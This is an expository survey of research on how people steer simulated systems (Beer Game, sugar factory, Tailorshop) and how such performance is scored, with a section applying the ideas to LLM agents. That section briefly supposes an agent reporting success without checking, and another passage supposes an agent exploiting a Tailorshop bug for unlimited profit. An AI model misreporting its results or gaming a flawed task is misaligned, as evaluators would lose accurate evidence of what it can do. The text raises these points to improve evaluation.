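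Feedback can be poor even when the figures are accurate. The fly count was correct, but the team could not tell from it what the spraying had prevented. Simpler experiments on stocks and flows show that delays make such judgements even harder. Dörner and Funke conclude from earlier work that performance in complex environments improves only with specific feedback. Hermida and Güss describe a study in which 110 students trained for up to seven hours on five simulations. The training helped them learn how a sixth simulation worked but did not help them control it. Hermida and Güss suspect that a lack of feedback was one reason.

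The success of the short lessons has more than one possible explanation. Donovan and colleagues spent ten minutes teaching a class of business students the steps of decision making and gave them three questions for reflecting on their own performance. These students ran the chocolate company better than a class that had no lesson. The lesson may have filled a gap in knowledge, reminded people to check their results, or made them notice when they were protecting their pride. The researchers also assigned whole classes rather than individual students, so the classes may have differed to begin with.

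### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The unchecked nutrition campaign shows how the explanations differ in practice, because each one implies a different remedy.

| Explanation | Why the team did not check | What should make it check |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting competence | The result might have been a failure | A success beforehand, even at something unrelated |
| Limited memory | It forgot the campaign among its other problems | A written list of measures still under way |
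| Missing knowledge | It did not know that eating less beef would free cattle for sale | An explanation of that link |
| Poor feedback | Nobody reported beef consumption unless the team asked | A yearly report on the effect of each measure |

An experimenter could assign these remedies at random and count how often people check their own measures. The first remedy is the most informative, because in PSI-theory any success fills the competence tank, even one unrelated to the task. Winning an easy quiz teaches a person nothing about cattle. If quiz winners then checked their measures more often than quiz losers did, memory, knowledge or feedback could not easily explain the difference.

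Another test would offer everyone a free report on their latest measure just after a good or a bad year. People protecting a feeling of competence should decline it more often after a bad year, while people who merely forget to check have no reason to decline it. The experimenter would also need to measure arousal and confidence before each decision, whereas the Lohhausen researchers measured self-confidence only afterwards. More than one cause may be at work, and different errors may have different causes.

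### Causes that could apply to an LLM agent

Three of these causes apply to an LLM agent whether or not it has feelings. Its memory is limited, because a language model can take in only so much text at once and the software around it may shorten or drop the record of earlier decisions. It may not know how the particular simulation works, or may bring in mistaken assumptions from its training. It also receives the same delayed and ambiguous feedback as a person. An agent that sees 30,000 flies one year and 30,500 the next could stop spraying for the same reason the managers did.

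There is much less reason to assume that an LLM agent protects a feeling of competence. An agent can be built without anything like the tanks in PSI-theory, and if it writes "I'm in trouble here", it may only be following the pattern of human writing. Its training could still produce behaviour that looks defensive. A model that learned from human text may imitate people who justify their past decisions, and a model that was rewarded for confident answers may report success without checking. So if an agent and a manager both fail to check a campaign, both cases count as "ballistic action", but they don't necessarily have the same cause.

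The causes of these errors are in one respect easier to investigate in an LLM agent than in a person, because an experimenter can save the simulation and the agent's record at a chosen moment, then continue from that point many times with one thing changed. Some copies could receive a full list of earlier measures, others an explanation of how the herd breeds, and others a remark that they have governed badly, with all the figures left the same. If the list alone makes the agent check its campaign, it may only need a better record. If the agent checks less often after the criticism, it has a habit that resembles the one Dörner and Güss describe. That would not show that the agent feels incompetent, but an evaluator should take the habit seriously in an agent that governs anything.

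## Delays, accumulation and overreaction in controlled tasks

Suppose a town has 60 nurses and needs 100. Hiring and dismissal each take two months to have an effect. One mayor looks at the gap each month and orders that many nurses. Another first subtracts the nurses already hired who have not yet started.

| Month | Nurses, first mayor | Order | Nurses, second mayor | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
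| 1 | 60 | +40 | 60 | +40 |
| 2 | 60 | +40 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 140 | −40 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 140 | −40 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | 60 | +40 | 100 | 0 |

The first mayor hires 40 nurses, still sees only 60 a month later, and hires another 40. When both groups have arrived, the town has 140 nurses, so the mayor dismisses 40, sees no change, and dismisses 40 more. The cycle repeats forever, although the town's need never changes. The second mayor avoids it by accounting for the supply line, which is everything ordered or started that has not yet arrived or taken effect.

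This town has no breeding animals, fires or shrinking water supply, so only the delay and the way the mayor orders can cause the swings. In Moro, an observer can hardly tell whether an adviser who drills too many wells has misjudged the cattle, the grass or the water, or has lost patience. Researchers therefore also use small tasks that isolate one or two difficulties.

### The Beer Game

The best known of these tasks is the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed to teach management students about economic dynamics. Researchers now also give it to LLM agents. Four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week the retailer turns over a card showing the customers' orders, ships beer to them and orders more from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Orders and shipments both take time to move along the chain,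 so a player waits three or four weeks for a delivery, and longer if the supplier has run out.

Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar a week. Every player puts a dollar into a pot, which goes to the team with the lowest total cost. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees consumer demand. The only disturbance to the system is a rise in that demand from four cases a week to eight in week five.

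*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989) analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. The players ran short of beer, ordered more and more, and then had far too much. The largest backlog averaged 35 cases, usually between weeks 20 and 25, and the largest inventory averaged 40 cases, usually about five weeks later. Swings in orders also grew from one stage of the supply chain to the next stage upstream, which is called the bullwhip effect. Customers raised their orders by four cases a week, but the factory's orders rose by 28, from 4 to a peak of 32.

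The average team's costs were ten times the benchmark. Sterman set the benchmark by simulating four players who all used one simple ordering rule and had no more information than the human players, then searching for the settings that gave the lowest costs. The game is too complicated mathematically to calculate the best possible play, so a better policy may exist, in which case people fell even further short of the optimum. Sterman discarded 37 of his 48 games because of bookkeeping errors. Those games tended to have slightly larger swings and higher costs, so the players he kept were probably a little better than average.

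Critics could object that Tanaland was simply unmanageable. The Beer Game is not, because a short rule does well with the same information.

### Sterman's ordering rule

Sterman also used this rule to describe what the human players did. It assumes that they start from a number they know well, the orders they expect from their own customer, and then adjust it for shortages:

O(t) = max{0, Lᵉ(t) + α·[S′ − S(t) − β·SL(t)]}

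Lᵉ(t) = θ·L(t−1) + (1 − θ)·Lᵉ(t−1)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| O(t) | Cases the player orders in week t, never less than zero |
| L(t) | Orders the player receives in week t, which drain the inventory |
| Lᵉ(t) | Orders the player expects to receive in week t |
| θ | How quickly the expectation follows recent orders, from 0 (never) to 1 (at once) |
| S(t) | The player's inventory |
| SL(t) | The supply line: orders in the mail, orders the supplier has not yet filled, and beer in transit |
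| S′ | The target, equal to S* + β·SL*, where S* is the inventory and SL* the supply line the player wants |
| α | The share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week |
| β | The share of the supply line that the player takes into account |

A player with β = 1 counts every case on order, as the second mayor counted nurses, while a player with β = 0 ignores orders until they arrive, as the first mayor did.

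Suppose customers want eight cases a week and deliveries take four weeks, so the player needs 32 cases on order at all times. The player wants 12 cases in stock, has none, and has 44 on order. The extra 12 will fill the gap when they arrive. If α is 0.5, a player with β = 1 orders 8 cases, just enough to replace what customers take. A player with β = 0 orders 14 and will keep ordering too much until the beer arrives.

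Sterman estimated the settings separately for each of the 44 players. The average β was 0.34, and only five players took more than two thirds of the supply line into account. In his simulations, a β of 1 gave the lowest costs. With a β of 0.34, the player in the example would order 12 cases, and the town would have 60, 60, 100, 126, 117, 94 and 85 nurses in successive months, followed by smaller and smaller swings. These swings are milder than the first mayor's, but in the Beer Game, swings in each player's orders become swings in the next player's demand.

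Ordering cautiously can partly make up for ignoring the supply line. If the first mayor ordered only half the visible gap each month, the town would have 60, 60, 80, 100, 110, 110, 105 and then 100 nurses in successive months. The overshoot would shrink from 40 nurses to 10, but the town would wait a month longer to reach 100. A mayor who counts the whole supply line can close the gap at full speed without overshooting, which is why the best α in Sterman's simulations was also 1.

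Two factory players in Sterman's games treated the supply line differently. The Grizzly player ignored it (β = 0) and tried to correct 65 percent of the shortfall each week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, the factory's rose to 50, and it later held 69 surplus cases. The Suds player faced larger distributor orders, which reached 50 cases, but counted the whole supply line and corrected 35 percent of the shortfall each week. This player damped the swing by raising the factory's orders less than the distributor had raised its own.

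The rule accounted for 71 percent of the variation in an average player's orders, a good fit for something so simple. It predicted costs less accurately. When Sterman simulated the games with each player's own settings, the simulated costs explained only 40 percent of the variation in the real ones. They were about 5 percent lower because the rule leaves out players' erratic changes from week to week.

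### Why players neglect the supply line

Players might overorder for good reasons, since they don't know what customers will want and can't be sure that their teammates will behave sensibly. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) tested the first reason by telling every player the distribution of customer demand and removing the usual operational causes of the effect. Swings in orders still grew along the supply chain.

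Participants in an earlier experiment by Sterman also neglected what they had already ordered, even though each made the investment decisions for a simulated economy alone, with complete information and no time limit. The same kind of rule accounted for 85 percent of the variation in their decisions.

A player might also have reason to count only part of an order placed with a supplier known to be short of beer. The benchmark doesn't fully rule this out, because Sterman assumed that all four simulated players used the same settings. Counting the whole supply line is best when the other players do the same, but the best share to count might be different when they panic. Suds's results suggest that counting all of it works well even then, though Suds is only one player.

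Forgetting seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because players wrote down every order they placed. Their beliefs about the game may matter more. Afterwards, Sterman asked them to sketch the customers' orders. Most drew a steep rise to between 12 and 40 cases a week, then a collapse to between 0 and 12. The real orders had risen once, by four cases, and stayed there. Some players refused to believe this when they saw the cards.

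These players blamed their results on fickle customers, and many thought better forecasts would have helped. But a player who ignores the supply line will overorder even with a perfect forecast. Players who blame the customers also find it harder to learn from a bad game, because they see no reason to order differently in the next one.

Sterman suspected that people fail to account for supply on order across whole markets, but he did not claim that real managers forget their own orders. In commercial construction, for example, each developer knows about its own unfinished buildings but not about everybody else's, so no one can subtract the total from demand. American production figures from 1947 to 1987 show larger swings in raw materials than in retail sales, which fits this idea, but the swings could have other causes, and the figures do not show how any manager made decisions.

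### Fires, fish and new products

A fire grows while the engines are on their way, whereas customers in the Beer Game keep ordering eight cases however long the player waits. If a fire doubles in size every ten minutes and engines take twenty minutes to reach it, a chief who sends as many as it needs now will have only a quarter of what it needs when they arrive. The first mayor's habit of responding to the visible gap led to too many nurses, but here the same habit leads to too few engines.

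The psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied simulated forest fires of this kind. *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games* (Bakken, 1989) reports that his successful participants planned for where the fire would be. Participants who did not think at least a couple of periods ahead never got their engines to the fire in time, and kept sending them to ground that had already burned. This comparison between better and worse participants doesn't prove that planning ahead made the difference, but it is very plausible given how a fire grows.

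The delay is harder to notice with natural resources, as it was with the groundwater in the dry town. In a fishery, a fleet that is far too large can still catch plenty of fish for the first few years, and by the time catches fall, the owner has already paid for the vessels.

In a 1998 experiment, Erling Moxnes gave participants an unfished stock to manage. Strohhecker, in *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, reports that 74 percent of them bought too many vessels and did worse than they could have. He also cites a 1993 experiment by Mark Paich and Sterman in which participants managed a new product and a naive rule outperformed them in 87 percent of cases. The rule is an example of a reference policy, and people's failure to match it shows that more elaborate decisions do not necessarily steer a system better.

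### Accumulation without any delay

A task with neither delays nor growth can test whether those are the only things that make people do badly. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students, mostly at MIT, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. All of the students had taken calculus. They had to find the minutes when the most people entered, when the most people left, when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest.

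Almost everyone could read the graph, with 96 and 95 percent answering the first two questions correctly. But only 44 percent knew when the store was fullest, and 31 percent when it was emptiest. Finding when the store was fullest takes no calculation. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two lines cross. To find when it was emptiest, the students only had to see that the store lost more people after that point than it had gained before it.

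The most common specific error, made by 29 percent, was to choose the minute when the store was filling fastest. The researchers call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. In a simpler version of the task, the differences between the numbers of people entering and leaving over twelve minutes are +1, +5, +1, +2, +1, +2, 0, −2, −9, −4, −5 and −4. The store gains the most people in the second minute, but the number inside keeps rising until the end of the sixth. Somebody who makes the same mistake about public finances will expect a government that halves its deficit to reduce its debt, although the debt is still growing.

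Cronin and his colleagues then tried to make the failure go away.

| Change to the task | Correct answers on when the stock was largest and smallest |
|---|---|
| Twelve minutes instead of thirty, as a line graph | 52 and 41 percent |
| The same data as a bar graph | 69 and 55 percent |
| The same data as a table | 54 and 45 percent |
| The same data as text | 47 and 42 percent |
| A bathtub instead of a store (other students, 30 minutes) | 23 and 31 percent, against 22 and 17 percent for the store |
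| Permission to leave early once all answers were right (other students, first attempt) | 16 and 13 percent, against 19 and 22 percent without it |

Bar graphs may have helped a little, but the difference from line graphs could be due to chance (p = 0.07 and 0.16). The bathtub comparison involved only 31 students, so it could have missed a real benefit.

Practice helped more. The students who could leave early had up to an hour, and the experimenter marked their wrong answers without explaining them. By the sixth attempt, 81 percent had found when the store was fullest and 84 percent when it was emptiest, and the rest never did. These percentages may overstate what the students learned, because a student can also find the right minute by ruling out the obvious wrong ones.

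In the simplest exercise, a store started empty, and every minute ten people entered and five left. The researchers asked 37 students how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. Eighteen got it wrong, most of them by answering 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. The exercise seems to have helped somewhat with a later graph. Of the students who had done it, 27 and 38 percent answered the graph's two stock questions correctly, compared with 8 and 16 percent of a similar group who had not. Nearly all the improvement was among students who had got the exercise right.

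In a final experiment, 282 students drew their own graphs of the number of people in the store. Just over half drew the right shape, and the share ranged from 83 percent for the easiest pattern to 19 percent for the hardest. Of the wrong drawings, 71 percent copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

Strohhecker tested whether people steer stocks badly because they don't understand accumulation, as researchers had assumed. In the study, 79 business students in Germany first ran the production of pump parts for 26 simulated weeks, with three weeks between starting a batch and finishing it. They then answered questions about accumulation, including a version of the store task, and got 49 percent right on average.

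Students who understood accumulation better ran the factory better, but the relationship was only moderate, and it almost vanished when Strohhecker controlled for intelligence and knowledge of economics. Understanding could still matter, since intelligent students may do well partly because they grasp accumulation more easily, and a single run is a noisy measure of skill. But an examiner can't replace a steering task with a written test of stocks and flows and assume it measures the same thing.

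### The sugar factory

Steering and explaining came apart more dramatically in the sugar factory, a task that Donald Broadbent and Dianne Berry used in 1984. The participant decides how many workers to employ and tries to keep the output at a target, usually 9,000 tons. As Fum and Stocco (2003), in *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning*, describe it, the factory follows this equation:

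P(t) = 2·W(t) − P(t−1) + ε

P(t) is the output in thousands of tons on trial t, W(t) is the number of workers in hundreds, and P(t−1) is the output on the previous trial. The last term, ε, is a random disturbance of −1, 0 or +1. W and P both range from 1 to 12, and the program cuts off any output beyond those limits.

The factory is awkward to control because the formula subtracts the last output, so a high output lowers the next one. Suppose the factory is producing 6,000 tons and the participant employs 900 workers. Leaving the disturbance aside, output rises to 12,000 tons. With the same 900 workers, it then falls to 6,000, rises to 12,000 again, and so on. To hit a target of 9,000 tons, the participant should choose a number of workers, in hundreds, halfway between the last output and the target, both in thousands of tons. That means 700 or 800 workers if the last output was 6,000 tons,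 and 900 if it was 9,000.

Participants get better at controlling the factory with practice, but they are bad at answering questions about how it works. Berry and Broadbent found that people who controlled it better tended to answer worse. Many psychologists took this as evidence for two separate ways of learning. One is deliberate and easy to put into words. In the other, people passively pick up which events go together and cannot explain what they have learned.

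The evidence was too weak to support that conclusion. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, point out that nine of the ten correlations in the 1984 study were negative, but only one of them and the average of all ten were significantly below zero. They also offer a more ordinary explanation that doesn't require a second kind of learning. The questionnaire asks what happens after a sample of the 144 possible combinations of workforce size and previous output. A participant who keeps hitting the target sees the same few combinations repeatedly, while one who misses sees more of them and can therefore answer more questions.

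The researchers tested this on 38 students. In the second block of 30 trials, students who saw more different combinations hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). Target hits and correct answers were hardly related (−0.10). The researchers then used a statistical model to set aside ten students who had either mastered the task or learned almost nothing. Among the other 28, the correlation between target hits and correct answers was −0.73. But the model had sorted the students by those same two scores, so that figure probably exaggerates the relationship.

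A second experiment went against the explanation. Buchner and colleagues gave one group a new target in every block and another group a constant target. The group with changing targets saw more combinations (39.5 on average against 31.1). If the explanation were right, that group should have remembered more of the system, but it answered fewer questions (8.2 of 24 against 9.7).

Fum and Stocco question whether good control requires knowledge of the system. They built a computer model that chooses among a few simple strategies, such as repeating the last number of workers or picking a number close to the target, and gradually favours whichever has worked. The model never learns the equation, but it improves about as much as people do. It also explains why performance depends on the target. People who aimed for 3,000 tons were on target 10.6 times in the first block, compared with 7.3 for those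 who aimed for 9,000. Both groups ran the same factory, so a participant can look more capable just because the experimenter chose an easier target.

Whether any of this learning counts as unconscious depends partly on the test. People who can't describe what they know may still answer a specific question correctly. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, report that a 1994 review by David Shanks and Mark St. John found no satisfactory demonstration of unconscious learning. Dienes and Berry propose a weaker standard, under which knowledge is unconscious if people answer correctly while believing that they are guessing. They concede that even by that standard, convincing evidence was still lacking. In a chapter on the control of complex systems, Berry concludes that people probably gain both conscious and unconscious knowledge from such tasks.

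### Players who did well

In some tasks, good players can explain what they are doing. Bakken had 50 MIT students play Sterman's investment game as homework and write reports on it. Lower scores are better, and the best possible was 19. The median in earlier groups had ranged from 230 to 560. Bakken compared 11 students who averaged less than 150 in their first two games with six who averaged more than 500. Seven of the 11 strong players, but only one of the six weak players, wrote both that the system has an equilibrium and that orders for capital generate more orders, because factories need machines to make machines.

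Broadbent had found no such link between performance and understanding in experiments published in 1978 and 1986. Bakken thinks this is because those tasks were linear, so people could control them by routine, whereas they have to work out the structure of the investment game. But he compared only a small number of students, leaving out the 33 who were not clearly strong or weak or who had played only once. The students also wrote about games they had already played, so some may have understood the system because they had done well, rather than the other way round. Even the strong players averaged 106, more than five times the best possible score (lower is better).

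Some of the 28 students who governed Hamurabi, a simulated farming state, mastered exponential change. In Bakken's game, the strong players still did better than the weak ones after he changed the pattern of demand, so they had learned something they could reuse. But Cronin and his colleagues note that learning in such systems is often slow and weak, even with repeated trials, unlimited time and rewards for good results.

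Players can also learn a lesson in one game that fails in another. Bakken observed a student who thought aloud as she played. In her first game, the student found that ordering more capital created more unfilled demand, and decided that cautious ordering was better. Her caution did little harm while demand rose only once, but it was disastrous when Bakken gave her a version in which demand kept growing. She needed three games to discover that she now had to order aggressively.

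## How performance in a simulation is scored

An examiner can score a run by the state of the system, by how the result compares with what a reference policy would have achieved, or by how the participant worked.

| Score | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final or average state | Whether the town or firm was in good condition | How much of that the participant caused, and whether anything better was possible |
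| Distance from a reference policy | How much better or worse the participant did than a known alternative | Whether the comparison was fair, and whether it used the right goal |
| Measures of the process, from logs or thinking aloud | What the participant asked, checked, changed and considered | Whether working that way led to a good result |

The Tailorshop, a simulated shirt workshop that Dörner developed, is a good case for comparing these scores. Dozens of studies have used it, and their conclusions often depend on how the researchers measured success.

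### A workshop with 24 variables

Funke (1983), in *Einige Bemerkungen zu Problemen der Problemlöseforschung*, describes the Tailorshop as a system of 24 linked variables, 11 of which the participant can change directly. For twelve simulated months the participant buys raw material, sets wages and the price of shirts, pays for advertising and repairs, hires workers, and buys machines and delivery vans. Output depends on workers, machines and material, and whichever runs short sets the limit. Sales depend on how many shirts are available and how many the customers want:

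Shirts wanted = 1.25 · (D/2 + 280) · e^(−P²/4250)

P is the price and D is the demand, which depends on the previous month's advertising, the number of vans and the shop's location, with some random variation. At the start, D is 767 and the price is 52 money units. Customers want 439 shirts a month at that price, but the eight workers can make only about 375. At a price of 58, customers want 376. A participant who can't make more shirts should charge more, while one who hires workers may be right to leave the price alone. Because the best price depends on the participant's other decisions, an examiner can't mark it against a single correct answer.

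### Scoring the state of the firm

Early studies scored performance by counting the months in which the firm's cash rose. To check this measure, the psychologist Wiebke Putz-Osterloh asked seven judges to rate graphs of 12 variables for upward development. The judges agreed closely, and their ratings correlated with the count at 0.83. But they may all have liked rising curves, which Funke suspected was also true of the people who rated the mayors of Lohhausen.

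A participant who buys a machine has less cash that month, even if the machine later pays for itself. Instead of counting the months in which cash rose, Funke counted the months in which the firm's total worth, including its machines, vans and stocks, rose. For the same 48 students, the two counts correlated at only 0.66, so the choice between them partly determines which students score as good managers.

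Total worth can still make a sensible investment look like a mistake. The formula values each unit of raw material at 2 money units, whatever it cost. Sager, Barth and colleagues list the program's prices in *Optimization as an Analysis Tool for Human Complex Problem Solving*. Material costs 5.19 in month 6 and between 6.77 and 8.02 in the next four months. Buying 1,000 units in month 6 for later use saves money but lowers the firm's recorded worth by 3,190.

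Scoring only the final worth avoids this problem, but it ignores everything after the twelfth month. The best decisions Sager and colleagues found for one participant's last month included no advertising, about five dismissals and a cut in maintenance from 1,400 to 34. A participant who kept the firm in good condition for the following year would score lower. Averaging the firm's worth over all twelve months would reward such last-month cuts less, but it would penalise early investment.

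In other simulations the participant has to reach a target, and the score is the distance from it. Researchers often square the misses, average them and take the square root. Two misses of 10 then give a score of 10, while misses of 0 and 20 give 14.1, although the total is the same. Funke, in *Dealing with Dynamic Systems*, points out that this works well only for people who understand the system. Someone acting at random may miss by 10,000 or by 100,000, and the difference doesn't reflect skill. He therefore takes the logarithm, which makes that difference count no more than the difference between missing by 1 and by 10.

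### The objection of Thalmaier and Funke

A fall in a firm's value from 250,000 to 200,000 over a year is a poor result if a good manager could have reached 400,000, but an excellent one if nobody could have exceeded 210,000. According to Funke, Thalmaier argued in 1979 that researchers must describe a system mathematically and understand its properties before they can understand how people behave in it.

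Thalmaier had 20 mathematics students practise landing a simulated spacecraft on the moon. They came to recognise that its motion was nonlinear, but compared with an optimal way of steering, they had great difficulty working out how the craft responded. An observer who saw only the bad landings could easily have blamed them on an inability to think nonlinearly.

Funke raised a similar objection to the Tailorshop after trying to calculate the best decisions for it. With help from mathematicians in Trier, he reduced the problem to one month and the linear parts of the system, and treated the random values as known. A standard method for such problems still found no optimum, apparently because the equations set no limit on the result. He concluded that it was hard to call anybody's performance good or bad.

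This objection applies to errors as well as success. If an error is a decision that puts a better result out of reach, identifying one requires knowing which results were achievable before and after the decision. An examiner can still rank two participants who started from the same position, but the ranking doesn't show whether either did well. The objection therefore weakens general claims that people fail at complex problems more than it weakens comparisons between people.

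### Finding where a participant lost value

Sager and colleagues later calculated what Funke could not, at least approximately. They turned the original program into equations and took the records of 174 participants. For each participant and each month, they searched for the decisions that would give the highest final worth, starting from the firm as the participant had left it. If V(k) is the highest final worth still possible at the start of month k, the participant's decisions in that month cost:

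Loss(k) = V(k) − V(k+1)

On average, V fell from about 398,000 before the first month to 221,000 before the last, dropping by between 13,000 and 19,000 each month. Individual participants may still have made blunders that don't show up in the average. One participant's firm rose and fell in worth as if good months had alternated with bad ones, but V declined at an almost constant rate, so the apparently good months were no better than the others.

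This method also handles irreversible early errors. Suppose two managers could each have reached 350,000 and both finish with 200,000. One lost 150,000 in the first month and made no further mistakes, while the other lost 12,500 every month. Their final scores are equal, and an average over the run would probably make the first manager look worse, because that firm was poor throughout. The monthly losses show that the first manager made one mistake and the second never improved.

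The calculation can also estimate which decisions cost the participant money. It gives each decision a shadow price, the amount by which the final result would change if the participant had chosen one unit more. In the last month, one participant charged 53 for a shirt when the best price was about 65. The shadow price was 473 per unit, so the low price cost roughly 5,600. The participant also spent 3,700 on advertising that month and lost all of it, because advertising works only in the following month. These estimates are local and become less reliable the further a decision is from the best one.

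The results have three weaknesses as a standard for judging people.

- Sager and colleagues could not prove that they had found the best decisions. A program that guarantees the optimum solved the last month in about three seconds, but it ran out of memory after seven hours on the last two months together. The figures above also allow fractions of workers and machines. With whole numbers, the average best result from the start was 340,000 instead of 398,000.
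- The Tailorshop has a mistake that makes unlimited profit possible, because every extra van brings more customers however many vans there are. Sager and colleagues worked around it by fixing the number of vans at whatever each participant had chosen, so their measure doesn't judge those choices. None of the 174 participants found the mistake, but people in a related study who played several times did. An AI agent that practises often could find it too, and a huge profit would then be poor evidence that it can run a firm.
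- The calculated solution uses the random events of all twelve months. It stocks up in month 6 because it takes account of prices that no participant could know. Part of the distance from this optimum is therefore missing foresight and not bad management. Sterman's benchmark for the Beer Game had no such advantage over the players.

In *A Decomposition Approach for a New Test-Scenario in Complex Problem Solving*, Engelhart, Funke and Sager designed a new version of the workshop with optimisation in mind. They replaced the vans with distribution sites and limited the number of sites. They argue that a score of this kind is objective only if the optimum is guaranteed. Even in the new version, a standard program needed more than ten minutes for just three simulated months, so they developed a way to calculate a ceiling that no participant can exceed. With this ceiling, an examiner can at least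 put an upper limit on how much a participant lost.

### Doing nothing, acting at random and following a simple rule

Some reference policies need no optimisation. The first is to do nothing, which separates the participant's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. In Funke's two-equation system, for example, Z falls from 100 to 35 in ten periods without any intervention, so a participant aiming for zero who finishes at 35 may have contributed nothing.

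The firm in the Tailorshop has material for only 16 shirts but pays about 14,500 a month in wages and other costs. If the participant does nothing, then by the published equations the firm's cash runs out after about a year and its total worth falls from 251,000 to about 50,000. A participant who ends with 200,000 has lost money but has still done far better than one who does nothing.

Now suppose a manager buys just enough material each month to keep the existing workers busy and changes nothing else. Under the same equations, the firm ends up worth about 200,000, so our participant did no better than this simple rule. If we had compared participants only with the inactive firm, this result would have looked like considerable skill.

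Random decisions show how good a result can be without any understanding. An examiner can run a simulated firm a thousand times with random decisions and count how many runs beat the participant's result. If 300 do, the participant's score is weak evidence of ability. If almost all the random runs end in bankruptcy, just avoiding bankruptcy is some evidence of ability.

A bad policy can also score well by luck. Suppose one water manager gains 5 points every year. Another runs down the reserves, gaining 10 points in a normal year and losing 200 in a drought, which comes one year in ten on average. Over ten years the second manager loses 110 points on average. But there is a 35 percent chance that no drought comes, in which case the second manager finishes with 100 points and the first with 50. The Tailorshop gives every participant the same random events, so none has better luck than another.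 To find out whether a policy would work under different events, the examiner has to repeat the run with new ones.

### What logs and spoken thoughts add

The program logs what participants do, but counting their actions doesn't measure how well they perform. In Funke's 1983 experiment, half the students received a diagram of how the workshop's variables were linked. They changed the number of workers 6.3 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they ran the workshop.

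Examiners can also ask participants to draw how they think the system works. Funke scores such drawings by giving credit for correct links and subtracting for invented ones:

Q = (1 − p) · (correct links / all real links) − p · (invented links / all possible invented links)

Here p is an allowance for guessing. When p is 0.5, a perfect drawing scores 0.5, and a drawing with every possible arrow or with none scores 0. The score can still mislead, because a wrong model may be good enough to steer by as long as conditions don't change much. Funke describes an experiment in which half of 32 students intervened in a system and the other half watched the same data. The students who intervened were later better at controlling the system but seemed to know less about its structure.

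Thinking aloud can reveal why somebody made a decision. A manager who overlooked the falling groundwater and one who accepted it in order to keep more cattle may drill the same well, and the difference wouldn't show in the log. Dörner and Funke defend the method as a valuable way to test theories, although psychologists distrusted it for many years. However, people don't say everything they consider, and having to talk may change how they work.

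### Conflicting goals

All the calculations for the Tailorshop assume that the owner's goal is profit. Engelhart and colleagues note that they could just as well have combined profit with the firm's reputation and other factors, but chose profit alone for comparability with the original. In a simulation of a town, it is harder to avoid deciding how to weigh different goals. For example, policy A might improve the budget by 30 points and lower the water supply by 20, while policy B improves both by 5.

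| Weights | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 0.6, water 0.4 | 0.6 · 30 − 0.4 · 20 = 10 | 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 5 = 5 |
| Budget 0.4, water 0.6 | 0.4 · 30 − 0.6 · 20 = 0 | 0.4 · 5 + 0.6 · 5 = 5 |

Policy A scores higher with the first set of weights and policy B with the second, although each policy's effects on the town stay the same. A single score therefore depends on a political choice about how much water a healthier budget is worth. The combined score for the mayors of Lohhausen also depended on such choices. The point scale matters too, because halving the number of points assigned to a given loss of water in effect halves the weight of water in the score.

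A computer can find the best policy for either set of weights, but the choice between the sets can't be settled mathematically. An examiner can show how that choice affects the ranking by reporting the budget and water results separately and stating the weight at which the ranking changes. In this example, A ranks first whenever the budget has more than half the weight, but a town that can't survive losing 20 points of water should reject A whatever the weights.

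## Whether the scores are reliable and what they predict

The mayors of Lohhausen also took two intelligence tests. Kreuzig, one of the researchers, wrote in 1979 that such demanding intellectual work ought to show an almost exemplary relationship with intelligence. In fact, the test results barely correlated with success in governing the town. (A correlation of 1 would mean that a test predicted success perfectly, and a correlation of 0 that it was no help.)

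Dörner concluded that intelligence tests don't measure what complex problems demand. In a test, the goal is clear, all the information is provided, and nothing changes while the person thinks. Dörner and Funke recall that the Lohhausen researchers credited success to staying calm and switching easily between analytic and more holistic thinking. The mayors also filled in a questionnaire afterwards about how they controlled their own thinking, and their answers correlated with success at 0.57. When Funke used the same questionnaire with the Tailorshop, the correlation was only 0.18 for answers given before the task and 0.27 for answers given after it, and both figures could be due to chance.

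Dörner's group proposed a separate ability, "operative intelligence". In *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, Süß and Kretzschmar (2018) object that nobody had shown that such an ability carried over from one simulation to another or predicted anything outside the laboratory. A missing correlation with intelligence is weak evidence for a new ability, since random scores wouldn't correlate with intelligence either.

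### How chance can hide a real relationship

Funke suspected that the success scores were too unreliable to correlate with anything, and that the students differed too little in intelligence. In the technical sense, reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. The lower it is, the more an observed correlation shrinks:

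observed correlation = true correlation · √(reliability of the test · reliability of the score)

Funke estimated the reliability of Tailorshop scores by asking 14 participants to run the workshop again after two weeks. The traditional score, the number of months in which cash rose, correlated at 0.20 between the two runs. His own score, the number of months in which the firm's total worth rose, correlated at 0.80.

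Suppose intelligence and skill at running the workshop truly correlate at 0.5, and the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9. With the traditional score, which has a reliability of 0.2, an experimenter would on average observe a correlation of 0.5 · √(0.9 · 0.2) = 0.21. With Funke's score, which has a reliability of 0.8, the experimenter would observe 0.5 · √(0.9 · 0.8) = 0.42. An experimenter testing 48 people, as in Lohhausen, would detect the larger correlation about 86 percent of the time and the smaller one about 30 percent of the time. Even a true correlation of 1 would appear as only 0.42 with the traditional score.

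Fourteen volunteers are too few to estimate the reliability of either score precisely. Given sampling error, the true reliability could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7 for the traditional score and from 0.5 to 0.9 for Funke's.

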